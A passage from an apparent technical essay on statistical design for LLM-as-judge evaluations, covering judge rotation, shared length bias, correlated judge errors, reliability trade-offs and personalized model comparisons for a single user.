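To test the method, they drew 5,000 smaller evaluations for each strategy from their MT-Bench scores, which cover ten answers to each question from each of the five models. Each smaller evaluation used five judge calls per question, and they compared the resulting rankings with the ranking from the full data:

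| Strategy | Kendall's tau with the full ranking | Different model in first place |
|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 0.661 | 51.3% |
| A random judge for each answer | 0.916 | 32.8% |
| All five judges for each answer | 0.938 | 27.2% |
| Rotation | 0.960 | 20.0% |

Most of the improvement comes from using more than one judge. The 20% for rotation matters less than it seems, because the full panel's averages for the top two models were nearly equal, at 8.75 and 8.72. On MindEval, which tests mental health support with 50 simulated patients, a single judge put a different model first 20% of the time, while the three strategies with several judges never did.

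Since the full ranking came from the same scores, the test shows that rotation recovers the panel's ranking with fewer judgments, but not that the ranking is correct.

The judges' offsets cancel completely in the proof because it treats the panel as fixed. The 300-call example still includes σ²mj/3 because it treats the three judges as a sample of those the evaluator might have used. If only those three judges matter, the term disappears and the detectable difference falls from 0.070 to 0.051.

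Giving judges equal turns may also be a poor choice when one costs ten times as much as another. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (2026) deals with judges that differ in price and noise, but it assumes their scores are uncorrelated.

### When all the judges share a bias

Rotation can't remove a bias that every judge shares, because the bias is part of μ. If all three judges favor long answers and this adds 0.04 to model A's score, A will get the extra 0.04 whichever judge scores each prompt.

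Language-model judges do make many of the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the correlation ρ between judges' errors when choosing the better of two answers. They converted it into an effective number of independent judges:

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The errors of ten judges based on five small open models had an average correlation (ρ) of 0.21, which makes the ten worth about 3.5 independent judges. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were much more accurate, at 92% on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth only 1.4. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found that nine older models from seven families were worth about 2.2 independent judges on a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Five of them would have been worth nearly 2.0.

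These figures don't mean that three current judges count as only 1.4 in a comparison of models. When all the judges misread the same answer, their scores for it move together, so a crossed pilot counts the mistake towards σ²mp or σ²mr:p. Using more prompts will average out such mistakes, unless the mistakes keep favoring the same model. The analyst still has to avoid counting three judges' verdicts on 100 prompts as 300 independent observations. In one set of resampled evaluations, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference 79% of the time when they counted votes this way, but 52% of the time when they counted each pair of answers once.

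A shared preference for one model is more serious because no design in the plan can reduce or even reveal it, so the evaluator has to compare the judges' scores with people's. In Kishore's simulated data, the judges' average scores met every usual standard for agreement with human raters. But compared with the humans, the judges gave 0.23 extra points, on a scale from 0 to 5, for every additional 9.5 words in an answer. Nora could score a sample of answers herself, and the evaluator could check whether the judges' scores rise relative to hers as answers get longer.

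### Plans for scoring answers

An ordinary confidence interval can leave out much of the uncertainty in an evaluation. In a simulation in Messing's April 2026 paper, 95% intervals were calculated from the spread of scores across items, using one judge and one wording of the judge's instructions. They contained the true value 42% of the time when there were few items and only 7% when there were many. Using three wordings and including their variance raised the figure to about 55%, and doing the same with three judges raised it to about 85%.

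Messing also compared the costs of different designs for a test of 141 answers to safety prompts. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. A design with five wordings and eight repeats of every judgment cost 120 times as much as the design with one judge and one wording, but cut the standard error by only another 3%.

Kishore's tutorial makes a similar comparison for simulated ratings of requests by English learners:

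| Wordings × judges × runs | Calls per answer | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 × 1 × 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 1 × 1 × 5 | 5 | 0.78 |
| 4 × 1 × 1 | 4 | 0.84 |
| 1 × 3 × 1 | 3 | 0.87 |
| 2 × 2 × 1 | 4 | 0.88 |
| 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 | 0.91 |
| 4 × 3 × 1 | 12 | 0.93 |
| 4 × 3 × 5 | 60 | 0.94 |

A single run with each of three judges is more reliable than five runs with one judge and one wording, and it costs less.

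These numbers aren't suitable for planning a comparison of models, because both studies measured differences between answers, not between models. Messing also notes that the method doesn't capture interactions between the judge and the system under test. Neither study varied the rubric's author. The warning about repeated runs still applies to the 300-call example. With one author and one judge, repeating every judgment without limit would lower the detectable difference from 0.107 to 0.104 at best.

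### A verdict for one person

To find out whether A or B is better for Nora, the evaluator needs many different prompts from Nora. Victor's prompts don't help, because the model that suits him may not suit her, and averaging their results would hide that difference. Asking her mortgage question 50 times doesn't help much either, since A may be better only at mortgage questions.

If the invented components also apply to her prompts, a single prompt with one author and one judge has a detectable difference of 0.69. With more prompts, shared among three authors and three judges, it falls as follows:

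| Prompts from Nora | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.222 |
| 50 | 0.112 |
| 100 | 0.089 |
| 300 | 0.070 |

If Nora writes the rubrics herself, the author term disappears, because her preferences are what the evaluation should measure. But she can still repeat a mistake across rubrics. If she carries a penalty for tables from one rubric to the next when she doesn't actually mind tables, the penalty will count against the same model every time, and adding prompts won't correct the error.

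Few people provide this much data. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) ranked models separately for individual users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. Only 115 of the 13,383 users in the dataset had voted at least 25 times, and they had asked an average of 59 questions each. The correlation between their personal rankings and the overall ranking averaged 0.04 under one standard rating method and 0.43 under another. The paper concludes that overall rankings fail most users.

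These data can't show that personal preferences differ that much, though they may well. The dataset covers 20 models and each vote involves two of them, so with 59 votes each model would appear about six times. Rankings based on so few votes would differ a lot from the overall ranking even if every user had the same preferences. The large gap between the two rating methods, which used the same votes, also suggests that the personal rankings are unstable. Splitting each user's votes in half and comparing the rankings from the two halves would show how much of the disagreement is noise.

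Even if all 25 votes compared the same two models, the winner's share would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. An evaluator working for Nora should therefore use the overall results to narrow the choice to two or three models, then have each one answer every prompt Nora can supply.
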